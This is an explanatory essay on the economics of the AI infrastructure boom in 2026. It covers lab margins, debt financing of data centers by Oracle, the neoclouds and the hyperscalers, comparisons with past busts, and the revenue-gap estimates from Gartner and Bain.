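In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months.

Suppose a lab charges $1 for a task that costs it 60 cents to run, and a year later that cost has fallen 13-fold, to less than 5 cents. If the lab can charge 50 cents, its profit per task rises from 40 cents to about 45. If competition also pushes the price down 13-fold, to about 8 cents, the profit falls to about 3 cents. The margin is still 40% of the price, but the lab has to sell 13 times as many tasks to earn the same profit. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who thinks Anthropic can cope with falling prices if usage grows faster than prices fall.

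Training makes the problem worse because the lab has paid for it in advance. The $10 billion model in the example would have earned $20 billion over a year at a constant price. If its price fell steadily by 13-fold over the year and usage didn't change, it would earn about $7.2 billion and never recover its cost. Usage would have to be almost three times as high on average for the model to earn $20 billion.

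Actual prices have not fallen this fast, because customers keep moving to newer and better models instead of buying last year's performance more cheaply. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 5% of second-quarter revenue, while a 13-fold yearly fall in prices equals 47% a quarter.

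Even so, $600 million matters to a company with thin margins. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% that quarter, largely because of the expensive short-term computing power. Adding the $600 million back would raise the margin to about 18%, though customers might have bought less at higher prices.

Evidence conflicts on whether cheaper computing has improved margins. OpenAI's audited accounts imply that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33% as the cost of running models quadrupled. The two calculations must treat some costs differently, perhaps the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free. The economist DeLong relays an estimate that Anthropic's margin on running models rose from about 38% to over 70%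 within a year.

Competition will probably decide who benefits from lower costs. Dubach reports that a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks at a thirtieth of the price. PitchBook (2026), which analyzes private companies, argues that such comparisons mislead buyers because cheap models fail more often and people have to fix their mistakes. It estimates that a typical office task costs $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5.83 with the cheapest model it compared. That estimate depends heavily on the value it puts on employees' time, so the expensive model's advantage would be smaller for tasks that software can check automatically. As cheap models become more reliable, paying more should make sense for fewer tasks.

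### Amazon, Uber and two companies that went bankrupt

Defenders of the labs often point out that Amazon and Uber lost money for years. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) also uses Amazon as a comparison, but as one of several companies that kept prices low to win customers. All of them eventually had to charge enough to cover their costs. The table adds Webvan, a grocery delivery company that went bankrupt and shut down, and WeWork, which rents out office space and kept operating after it came out of bankruptcy.

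| Company and period | Revenue | Loss | Loss per dollar of revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2000 | $2.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.51 | First full-year profit in 2003 |
| Uber, 2019 | $14.1 billion | $8.5 billion | $0.60 | First yearly operating profit in 2023 |
| WeWork, 2018 | $1.8 billion | $1.9 billion | $1.06 | Filed for bankruptcy in 2023, came out of it in 2024 |
| Webvan, 2000 | $0.18 billion | $0.45 billion | $2.54 | Bankrupt and shut down in 2001 |
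| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 | Not yet known |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.03 | Not yet known |

The older companies' figures are net losses, while the labs' are operating losses (adjusted, for OpenAI), because convertible notes distort the labs' net losses. OpenAI looks more like WeWork than like Amazon, but four companies picked for being famous can't show what level of losses is dangerous. OpenAI's revenue also nearly tripled from a year earlier, while Uber's grew by about a quarter in 2019. Fast growth alone doesn't make a company safe, since WeWork's revenue doubled in 2018.

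Amazon and Uber could cut their spending without losing most of their customers. Amazon closed warehouses and laid off staff in 2001. Uber sold its self-driving car unit in 2020 and later raised its fares. WeWork couldn't do the same, because it had signed leases lasting many years while its own customers could leave at short notice. AI labs are somewhere in between. They can cut research quickly, but their models would soon be out of date. Like WeWork, they also have long contracts with suppliers, while their customers can switch.

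Amazon was also lucky with its timing. It raised about $670 million by selling bonds in February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked, and might have run out of cash without it. Anthropic now has a similar but far larger cash reserve. OpenAI may still have to raise money in a worse market.

Amazon survived, but its share price fell by 94% between December 1999 and September 2001, and people who had bought at the top had to wait until 2009 to recover their money. An AI lab could likewise become highly profitable after its shareholders had lost most of their money.

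## How debt could turn disappointment into a downturn

Debt makes a fall in AI expectations far more dangerous for Oracle, the neoclouds and data center developers than for the other hyperscalers, which could repay their debts from the profits of their older businesses. The weaker borrowers need new loans to finish their projects. Many of them also rely on payments from OpenAI, which itself needs outside funding.

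### Why a borrower can't wait

Amazon's shareholders could keep their shares through the years after the dot-com crash because nobody could make them sell. But a borrower has to make payments on fixed dates, whatever the technology's long-term prospects.

Suppose a data center costs $100, and its owners put in $20 and borrow $80. If its value falls by 20%, the owners still owe $80 on a building worth $80, so they have lost their entire $20. If they had paid the full $100 themselves, they would have lost a fifth of their money.

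| Fall in value | Value of the data center | Owners' stake | Lenders' loss if they have to sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $20 | None |
| 10% | $90 | $10 | None |
| 20% | $80 | $0 | None |
| 40% | $60 | $0 | $20, a quarter of the loan |

As long as the rent covers the loan payments, a fall in the building's value doesn't force the owners to act. They usually run into trouble when the loan falls due. If the building is worth $90 by then and new lenders will still lend only 80% of its value, the owners can borrow $72 and have to cover the other $8 themselves. Owners who don't have $8 must sell, or let the lenders sell. Those sales lower the price of similar data centers, so the next owners to refinance face a bigger gap. Lenders then become reluctant to fund new projects, and chip orders fall.

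### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity make an economy fragile, because borrowers and lenders who have done well take on more and more risk. Minsky sorted borrowers by how much of their debt they can pay from the cash their business brings in. (The name of the third group, Ponzi, doesn't imply fraud.)

In this example, the $80 loan carries 8% interest, or $6.40 in the first year, and the owners must also repay $10 of the principal each year. The third column shows the data center's rent after running costs.

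| Minsky's name | What the borrower can pay | Example | AI companies that roughly fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Interest and principal | $20 | Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta |
| Speculative | Interest only | $12 | Oracle, if it stopped building |
| Ponzi | Neither, without new loans or asset sales | $5 | Oracle and many neoclouds while they expand |

A borrower can move down the table without any change in its business. A data center that earns $7 can pay the interest on $80 of debt at 8%, which is $6.40. If the rate rises to 10%, the interest is $8 and the owners have to borrow to pay it. This is one reason rising interest rates have hurt the neoclouds so much.

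Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta belong in the first group because their operations generated more than $500 billion of cash in 2025. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the debt of the seven largest AI firms, which also include Oracle, Nvidia and Broadcom, should exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. If the four stopped building, they could pay off their debts in less than two years. They borrow because they want to build faster than their cash allows.

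Oracle is harder to classify. 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026) puts Oracle's long-term debt at $149 billion, up from $96 billion a fiscal year earlier, and its cash at $31.3 billion. At 5%, interest on that debt would be about $7.5 billion a year, which Oracle's software business can cover. But the rating agency S&P expects Oracle's spending to exceed its operating cash flow by about $42 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2027, nearly double S&P's earlier forecast. Oracle has to raise that money from lenders or shareholders.

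Which group CoreWeave belongs to depends on whether one counts the depreciation of its chips. In the third quarter of 2025 it had an operating profit of $52 million and owed $311 million in interest, which would put it in the third group. Before depreciation and some other costs, it earned $838 million, more than twice the interest it owed. Revenue from its existing contracts can probably repay the loans that funded them, but CoreWeave needs new loans to grow and to replace its chips when they become obsolete.

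### How much AI companies have borrowed

Hyperscalers funded much of the first $500 billion to $600 billion of the buildout from their own profits, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The bank cites estimates that companies will invest $3 trillion to $5 trillion in AI data centers over the next three to five years, which is more than even the hyperscalers can fund from profits.

Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 range from about $300 billion to almost $700 billion, mostly because they cover different borrowers and kinds of debt. 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026) counts only bonds, while EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) compares several broader totals.

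| Who counted | What the total covers | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' bonds, forecast for the full year | Over $305 billion |
| 金融界 | Bonds of hyperscalers and data center developers, to late October | Nearly $368 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | AI-related debt, to July | $489 billion |
| Market estimate in EconoTimes | AI-related debt, to November | $599 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Debt related to advanced computing, to October | Over $680 billion |

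The Federal Reserve's total for this year is about five times what companies borrowed for advanced computing in all of 2023, and it leaves out securities that borrowers place directly with a few investors. The Fed puts companies' outstanding public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion. If both figures cover the same securities, companies took on about 60% of that debt this year.

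Much of the new debt doesn't come due for a long time. Google even sold a 100-year bond in February (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). So a bad year for AI wouldn't force the hyperscalers to refinance most of their bonds. Neoclouds' loans generally come due much sooner.

The companies have promised far more than they have borrowed. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have signed more than $1 trillion in leases that haven't started yet. They also have more than $2 trillion in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts. A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay for computing power or equipment even if the buyer no longer wants it. None of this $3 trillion appears on their balance sheets as debt.

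The Bank of England's estimate for the hyperscalers is just over $4 trillion, but it includes ordinary debt. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. With its estimate of debt added, the Fed's total is about $3.8 trillion, so the two central banks' estimates roughly agree, though they cover somewhat different companies.

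These totals overstate the danger. The Fed adds up future payments without discounting them, so $10 billion due in ten years counts as $10 billion, though it's worth about $4.6 billion today at an 8% discount rate. In return for their payments, the companies will also get data centers and computing power that they can use or rent out. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) notes that the $4 trillion measures obligations rather than losses.

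### Five ways to pay for a data center

| Method | Example | Size | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | Meta, October 2025 | $30 billion | Meta's shareholders |
| A separate company that borrows | Meta and Blue Owl's Hyperion campus, October 2025 | About $27 billion | Blue Owl's funds, then Meta through a guarantee |
| Loans secured on chips | CoreWeave, July 2025 | $2.6 billion | CoreWeave's shareholders, then the lenders |
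| Private credit | Apollo's loan for chips that xAI rents, January 2026 | $3.5 billion | The chips' owners, then Apollo's funds |
| Circular investment | Nvidia's purchase of OpenAI shares, February 2026 | $30 billion | Nvidia's shareholders |

**Hyperscaler bonds** are the simplest of these. When Meta sells bonds, it owes the money whether or not its AI projects work, and it can repay the debt from advertising revenue. Bondholders would lose money only if Meta as a whole got into financial trouble. Such deals have become routine. In August, *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) reported that Alphabet was preparing a $25 billion bond sale, and that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had already sold about $194 billion of bonds this year.

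**Separate companies** keep the debt off the hyperscaler's books. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes the usual arrangement, in which outside investors own most of a new company that borrows money and builds the data center. The hyperscaler keeps a minority stake, signs a long lease or a contract for computing power, and may add guarantees. It then reports annual rent instead of a large upfront investment.

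At Hyperion, in Louisiana, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the company and Meta owns 20%. Meta can leave after four years of its lease, but it has promised to make up the difference if the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts this guarantee at $28 billion and says that such guarantees don't count as liabilities. If the campus were worth $18 billion when Meta left, Meta would owe $10 billion. The bondholders are therefore fairly safe as long as Meta can pay.

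The Hyperion bonds pay 6.58% interest, roughly a percentage point more than Meta paid on its own 30-year bonds that month. On $27 billion, the difference is about $270 million a year. Meta presumably thought the freedom to leave and a balance sheet with less debt were worth the extra interest.

**Loans secured on chips** are riskier because the borrower has little else to offer as collateral. CoreWeave used its $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's payments are supposed to repay the loan, and if they stop, the lenders can take the chips. The interest rate is 4 percentage points above a market rate that moves with the Federal Reserve's. Material Tech reports that the startups Crusoe, Fluidstack and Lambda also borrow against their chips.

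Chipmakers often guarantee lenders a minimum resale value for these chips, according to Yicai's summary of the Fed's report. The guarantees make the loans cheaper, but in a downturn Nvidia would have to pay out on old chips just when customers were buying fewer new ones.

An investment company bought $5.4 billion of chips and leased them to xAI. **Private credit** funds run by the investment firm Apollo lent the buyer 65% of the price, so the chips could lose 35% of their value before they were worth less than the loan. Nvidia, which made the chips, also invested in the buyer.

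Goldman Sachs counts nearly $200 billion in private deals for data centers since the start of 2025. The money often belongs to people who don't know about these deals. Lichtenberg reports that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and business development companies (funds that lend mainly to midsize firms) hold the riskier parts of data center debt. Banks also lend to private credit funds. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, could identify about $220 billion of these credit lines, but Shaping Tomorrow notes that commercial estimates reach $500 billion.

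In a **circular investment**, a company invests in a customer that buys its products. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI isn't debt, because OpenAI doesn't have to repay it. Nvidia had signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI spends $20 billion of the $30 billion on those chips, Nvidia reports $20 billion in sales that it has in effect paid for itself. Lenders may then treat those sales as evidence of demand when they decide how much to lend against chips.

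Lee reported that Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. This guarantee is much closer to debt, because if OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would owe cash on top of its other losses.

### What happens if OpenAI can't pay

Long contracts with AI labs persuade lenders to fund many of these projects. Anthropic's listing documents show a computing bill of $518 billion, according to Almazora. OpenAI's largest known contract is with Oracle. In July, S&P attributed about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future revenue to OpenAI. That total has since grown to $664 billion, and *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts OpenAI's share at 45%. By either estimate, OpenAI has promised Oracle around $300 billion.

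When the contract became public in 2025, news reports said it would run for about five years from 2027. OpenAI would then pay one supplier $60 billion a year, which is more than its current annualized revenue of about $50 billion. OpenAI forecasts that it will use up its present cash in late 2027, so it needs both rapid growth and new investors to make these payments.

Oracle has leased buildings and ordered equipment to serve OpenAI, and it would owe the full amount even if OpenAI's payments slowed, as Quirke points out in *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (2026). Developers use Oracle's leases to get construction loans. A lender to a data center in New Mexico may therefore believe it's relying on Oracle, but Oracle relies on OpenAI, which relies on investors who buy its shares.

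OpenAI and Oracle would probably renegotiate before anyone defaulted. If OpenAI paid $30 billion a year for ten years instead of $60 billion a year for five, the total would be the same, but at a discount rate of 8% the present value of the payments would fall 16%, from $240 billion to $201 billion. Oracle would also receive only half as much cash during the years when its own bills were highest.

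The damage would depend heavily on why OpenAI had failed. If its customers had moved to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more computing power and might rent the same data centers. If customers were instead using less AI, there would be little demand for the spare capacity, and lenders who seized chips would have to sell them while many other lenders were doing the same. Chips are poor collateral because they are likely to lose value just when the borrower stops paying.

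### Where borrowing costs have risen

S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, on July 9. Microsoft has the top rating, AAA, Alphabet has AA+ and Amazon has AA. One more cut would make Oracle's bonds "junk", and many insurers and funds with limits on how much junk they can hold would have to sell. The price of Oracle's debt already reflects some of this risk. *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investors were valuing the debt closer to junk by July.

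Insuring $100 of Oracle's debt against default cost about $3 a year on November 12, up from less than 60 cents a year earlier, by Dubitsky's figures. This price gives a rough estimate of the chance of default that investors have in mind:

yearly chance of default ≈ yearly cost of insurance / loss if the company defaults

Traders usually assume that lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default. For Oracle, an annual insurance cost of $3 per $100 of debt therefore implies a 3 / 60, or 5%, chance of default each year, and nearly a 25% chance over five years. CoreWeave's record cost of $12.70 implies about 20% a year, or roughly two-thirds over five years. The real chances are probably lower, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk, and some investors buy insurance on Oracle to bet against AI in general. But the gap between the two companies still suggests that investors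 consider CoreWeave much more likely to default.

Dubitsky adds that an $18 billion loan for a New Mexico data center that Oracle will use has traded at 90 cents on the dollar. Lenders who sold at that price took a 10% loss, even though no missed payments had been reported.

Dubitsky thinks Oracle's rating should be six notches lower, because its debts are 9.3 times its earnings and an investment-grade company's should be closer to three times. Counting leases and purchase contracts as debt presumably explains much of the difference from S&P's view. Koharki also thinks S&P has been too generous (*S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, 2026). In December 2025, Dubitsky predicted that Oracle might become the largest company ever to fall from investment grade to junk. The July cut moved Oracle closer to junk, but it is still investment grade.

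So far, the strongest borrowers show little sign of strain. Yicai reports that the extra interest investment-grade companies pay over government bonds has barely changed since the Fed's previous report, and that it has risen only slightly for high-yield companies. The Bank of England found larger increases among lower-rated companies connected to AI. Lenders appear worried about particular companies but haven't given up on AI as a whole.

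### The telecom bust

The Fed compares the data center boom with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, and says that data center investment may soon be growing faster than telecom investment did then. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic. Traffic grew quickly, but the companies had built far more capacity than it needed, and prices collapsed. Some companies swapped capacity with each other and reported the swaps as sales. In July 2002, WorldCom, which had also committed accounting fraud, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Its bondholders eventually got back about 36 cents on the dollar.

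Equipment makers had made the boom bigger by lending customers the money to buy their products. By 2000 Lucent, the largest in America, had promised customers about $8.1 billion, nearly a quarter of its yearly sales. One customer was Winstar, a young company that offered wireless connections to office buildings. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, soon after Lucent refused to lend it any more. It owed Lucent more than $700 million, so Lucent lost the loan as well as a customer. Lucent's sales fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002.

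Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus alone equals about half its sales in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, so Nvidia has promised more relative to its sales than Lucent did. But Nvidia made a profit of about $120 billion that year, while Lucent made little more than $1 billion in 2000. Nvidia could pay the entire guarantee from one year's profit and survive.

AI borrowers are also stronger on average. Many of the telecom companies that failed were young, unprofitable and funded by junk bonds, whereas investment-grade technology companies have issued most of this year's AI debt. Most of the fiber was unused when the bust came, while AI companies have been short of chips. Neoclouds are the AI borrowers most like the telecom startups, since they borrow at high rates to build capacity for a few large customers who might not need it later.

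The telecom bust ruined many lenders and shareholders, but the recession of 2001 was mild. A similar AI bust could be bad for the stock market without causing a banking crisis.

### What the central banks say

Officials have become more worried over the past year. In October 2025, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters that debt wasn't financing the AI boom, so a bust would mainly hurt shareholders. His view was reasonable then, but this year's borrowing has made it outdated. By May 2026, according to Shaping Tomorrow, the IMF was warning about circular financing among AI companies.

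The BIS found earlier this year that the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt had risen, especially for those with lower credit ratings. It attributed the rise to the amount of new debt and uncertainty about whether the projects would pay off. Since then, Oracle's rating has fallen and insuring its debt has become much more expensive.

In November, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It thinks trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others, because the same large companies act as investors, customers and suppliers. According to Morningstar, the Bank worries that hedge funds with heavy losses on AI shares might have to sell government bonds. Some funds did reduce their borrowing during this autumn's falls, which made the falls steeper but had little effect on other markets. The Bank also suspects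 that AI companies' heavy borrowing has pushed up interest rates for everyone else. If so, the higher rates also make weaker AI companies more likely to default.

In November, the Federal Reserve's financial stability report included a section on data center debt for the first time. In a survey for the report, 87% of 23 contacts at banks, funds and other firms named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. Some had cyberattacks or high share prices in mind, so the figure overstates the worry about debt. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that complicated deals "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because investors who can't tell who will bear the losses may sell everything that could be affected.

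None of these institutions predicts a crash. Their job is to look for what could go wrong, and they have warned about many things that never happened, so their figures are more useful than their concern.

### Who can rely on strong cash flow

The usual reply is that the companies doing most of the borrowing can easily afford it. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, said in August that companies with high earnings were managing the debt, and that it wasn't a serious worry for financial stability at that point, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). Federal Reserve staff had made a similar argument early in the year, noting that most technology firms had little debt and so had room for more. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of Apollo, adds that the data center boom is less than half the size of the housing boom of the 2000s,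 which peaked at 6.6% of American GDP. (Apollo lends to AI projects, so it benefits if people find them safe.)

This reply is convincing for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and for the people who own their bonds. It also suggests that a repeat of 2008 is unlikely. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities. But much of that would be safe even in an AI bust, and banks' capital is near record levels.

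Oracle owes too much relative to the cash it generates, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave need new loans to keep expanding. Data center developers with a single tenant are also vulnerable if that tenant depends on OpenAI. Investors who hold the riskier parts of these companies' debt can't count on Microsoft's profits to cover their losses unless Microsoft has guaranteed the particular project, and even then the guarantee may cover only part of the loss.

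The reply also doesn't apply to shareholders in chipmakers and construction companies. Hyperscalers can protect their own finances by building less, at least where they haven't already signed contracts, but these suppliers would then lose revenue.

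## Whether AI revenue can cover the spending

Data center owners probably won't recover their AI spending by 2030, even if AI revenue keeps growing by about 40% a year. In October 2026 Gartner put the shortfall at $4.9 trillion. Much of that seems to come from requiring all equipment, even equipment installed in 2030, to pay for itself by the end of that year. By a rough estimate, the shortfall would be a little under $1 trillion if equipment earned revenue for six years, and more than $2 trillion if it did so for only three.

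### Gartner's calculation

On October 14, Gartner (2026) warned that, by the end of 2030, over $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be "exposed to impairment". An impairment is a write-down, which a company makes when an asset is worth less than its value in the books. Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, gives the reasoning:

1. AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 through 2030.
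2. To pay for the investments they have announced, meet the cost of financing them and earn a 12% return, data center owners need revenue of $8.5 trillion through 2030.
3. Of everything businesses and consumers pay for AI in that period, at most $3.6 trillion will be attributable to the data centers.
4. The owners will therefore miss the return they need, and will almost certainly have to write down assets.

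The warning applies only if AI providers keep spending at their current pace. If they do, Gartner expects the exposure to pass $4 trillion through 2032 and the 12% return to come no earlier than the end of 2032.

The $3.5 trillion figure comes from comparing money going out with money coming in, and the hype cycle plays no part in it. *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* (Dina, 2026) credits the analysis to Will Sommer, Mark McDonald and John Lovelock. A commentator who cites the figure as proof that AI is entering the trough of disillusionment is therefore confusing two Gartner products. The cash flow forecast also fits poorly with a trough, because it assumes that customers will spend far more on AI every year.

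### Is $4.4 trillion one year's revenue?

Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, gives figures that seem to conflict with those above: AI software, services and consumer products will bring in $4.4 trillion "by 2030", and at most 30% of that will go toward the underlying infrastructure. Thirty percent of $4.4 trillion is about $1.3 trillion, not $3.6 trillion, which would require a total of $12 trillion.

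The figures are consistent if $4.4 trillion is the revenue for 2030 alone. In May, Gartner (2026) forecast AI spending for 2025 through 2027. The first three rows of this table show that forecast without infrastructure. The other rows assume steady growth to $4.4 trillion in 2030, or 40% a year.

| Year | AI revenue, excluding infrastructure |
|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.8 trillion |
| 2026 | $1.2 trillion |
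| 2027 | $1.6 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $3.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $4.4 trillion |
| Total | $13.3 trillion |

The first three years already add up to about $3.6 trillion, so a six-year total of $4.4 trillion would require AI revenue to collapse after 2027. If $4.4 trillion is instead the figure for a single year, $3.6 trillion is 27% of the six-year total, or 29% if the count starts in 2026, both just under Hong's 30%. The one-year reading is therefore far more plausible, though it is an inference, and Hong's categories may not match Gartner's table exactly.

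The spending figures are also consistent. Hong puts capital spending at $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030. Subtracting the $6 trillion for 2027 onward and the nearly $1 trillion for 2026 leaves a little over $0.5 trillion for 2025, which is plausible.

Revenue of $4.4 trillion in 2030 would be almost four times this year's, so the forecast is not pessimistic about demand and may even be too optimistic. IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026) reports that Gartner sees a $1.2 trillion opportunity in AI services by 2030. If services bring in only that much in 2030, revenue from everything else would have to grow by more than 50% a year from 2027 for the total to reach $4.4 trillion.

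### How much of the revenue reaches the data centers

With total revenue of $12 trillion, the gap depends heavily on the share that goes to infrastructure:

| Share of AI revenue for infrastructure | Revenue for data centers | Gap against $8.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.4 trillion | $6.1 trillion |
| 30% | $3.6 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| 40% | $4.8 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| 50% | $6.0 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
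| 71% | $8.5 trillion | None |

A low share is reasonable for much of this revenue. IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026) reproduces the November forecast, in which services make up 45% of non-infrastructure spending in 2027. A consulting firm that charges a bank $10 million to reorganize its data may need very little computing power. An AI lab needs a lot of it. In 2025, OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft alone exceeded its revenue, and investors paid the difference.

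The 30% may be too low if labs earn a growing part of the revenue. It may also leave out returns that never appear as AI revenue, which could be large for companies like Meta. Meta uses AI to choose posts and ads, and if better choices raise its advertising revenue, its chips have produced a return even though nobody bought an AI product.

### What if the equipment keeps earning after 2030?

The $8.5 trillion is $1 trillion more than total capital spending from 2025 through 2030. Gartner therefore seems to require owners to recover the full cost by the end of 2030. That's a harsh test, because the owner of a server installed in December 2030 would have less than a month to recover its cost.

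A fairer test counts only the part of the equipment that owners use up each year. Suppose they spend $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1.0 trillion in 2026, and then $1.1, $1.4, $1.6 and $1.9 trillion over the next four years. (The totals match Gartner's, but the split after 2026 is a guess.) If they buy at an even pace through each year and everything loses value evenly over six years, they will have used up about $3.0 trillion of the $7.5 trillion by the end of 2030. A 12% return on the money they haven't yet recovered adds about $1.5 trillion.

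| What revenue has to cover by the end of 2030 | Revenue needed | Gap against $3.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner's test | $8.5 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| All capital spending, with no return | $7.5 trillion | $3.9 trillion |
| Equipment used up over three years, with a 12% return | $5.9 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Equipment used up over six years, with a 12% return | $4.5 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
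| Equipment used up over six years, with an 8% return | $4.0 trillion | $0.4 trillion |

The required return matters much less than the time owners have to recover their spending. Even owners who accept no return would be $3.9 trillion short if they had to recover it all by 2030. If equipment lasts six years and owners require a 12% return, data centers would need about 38% of AI revenue, not far above Gartner's 30%.

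These estimates are rough and may be too favorable. Owners also have to pay for electricity and staff, which would widen every gap unless the $3.6 trillion already excludes those costs. The estimates also depend on the years after 2030 going well, because if equipment lasts six years, owners would still have about $4.5 trillion of cost to recover at the end of 2030. This suggests reading the $3.5 trillion as most of the value that would remain on the owners' books, not as an estimate of their losses.

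### Two estimates from Bain

The consulting firm Bain uses a much simpler method. Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, reports that Bain expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031. Cloud providers' capital spending has tended to be about 25% of revenue, so:

revenue needed = $1.5 trillion / 0.25 = $6 trillion a year

Bain expects existing AI products to bring in only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of that. It suggests ads in chatbots could add $100 billion to $200 billion, self-driving vehicles and other automation $400 billion, and robots and industrial simulations $900 billion. The remaining amount, about $2.7 trillion a year, would have to come from products that mostly don't exist yet, such as AI-designed drugs and battery materials. Quinn (2026) therefore argues in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* that AI has to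 do more than raise productivity.

The revenue the industry needs depends on the assumption that capital spending is 25% of revenue, which is typical of cloud companies but not a fixed rule. At 35%, the industry would need $4.3 trillion a year, about what Gartner expects AI products and services to earn in 2030. But a company that spends 35% of its revenue on equipment needs either high profit margins before equipment costs or equipment that lasts a long time.

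Bain and Gartner both find a large gap, but they disagree about revenue. Gartner's forecast for 2027, excluding infrastructure, is already near the top of Bain's range for 2031. Gartner presumably counts a lot of consulting and ordinary software with AI features, some of which customers would have bought anyway. Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, also notes that the two firms' figures differ somewhat in scope. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, and both firms also sell advice to companies worried about AI spending.

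The estimates also change quickly. A year earlier, Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) put the revenue needed at $2 trillion a year, applying the same ratio to $500 billion of spending. The requirement has since tripled because the spending forecast did. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner raised its forecast of data center spending in 2030 by 58%, to $2.16 trillion, in a single quarterly update.

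Revenue forecasts haven't kept up with forecasts of infrastructure spending. Between May and November, Gartner raised its forecast of AI infrastructure spending in 2027 by 27%, from $1.9 trillion to $2.4 trillion, but raised its forecast of all other AI spending that year by only 3%. Gartner attributes part of the infrastructure increase to "memflation", the rising price of AI servers as memory gets more expensive, so that part doesn't buy more computing power.

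### Three years or six

How long chips last also affects the profits companies report today. A company spreads the price of a chip over the years it expects to use it, recording part of the price each year as an expense called depreciation.

Suppose a company buys $6 billion of chips that bring in $2.5 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. Depreciation is $2 billion a year if the company spreads the purchase price over three years, and $1 billion a year if it spreads it over six.

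| Assumed life | Yearly profit, years 1–3 | Yearly profit, years 4–6, if the chips keep earning | If the chips are worthless after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | No write-down |
| Six years | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion write-down |

The assumption triples reported profit in the first three years, though the company's cash is the same. Total profit is also the same either way, at $9 billion over six years if the chips keep earning, or $1.5 billion if they become worthless after three. But a company that buys more chips every year always has a lot of new ones, so a generous assumption can inflate its reported profits for as long as the boom continues.

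In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle depreciated their servers over up to six years, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon had just shortened the depreciation period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was advancing so fast.

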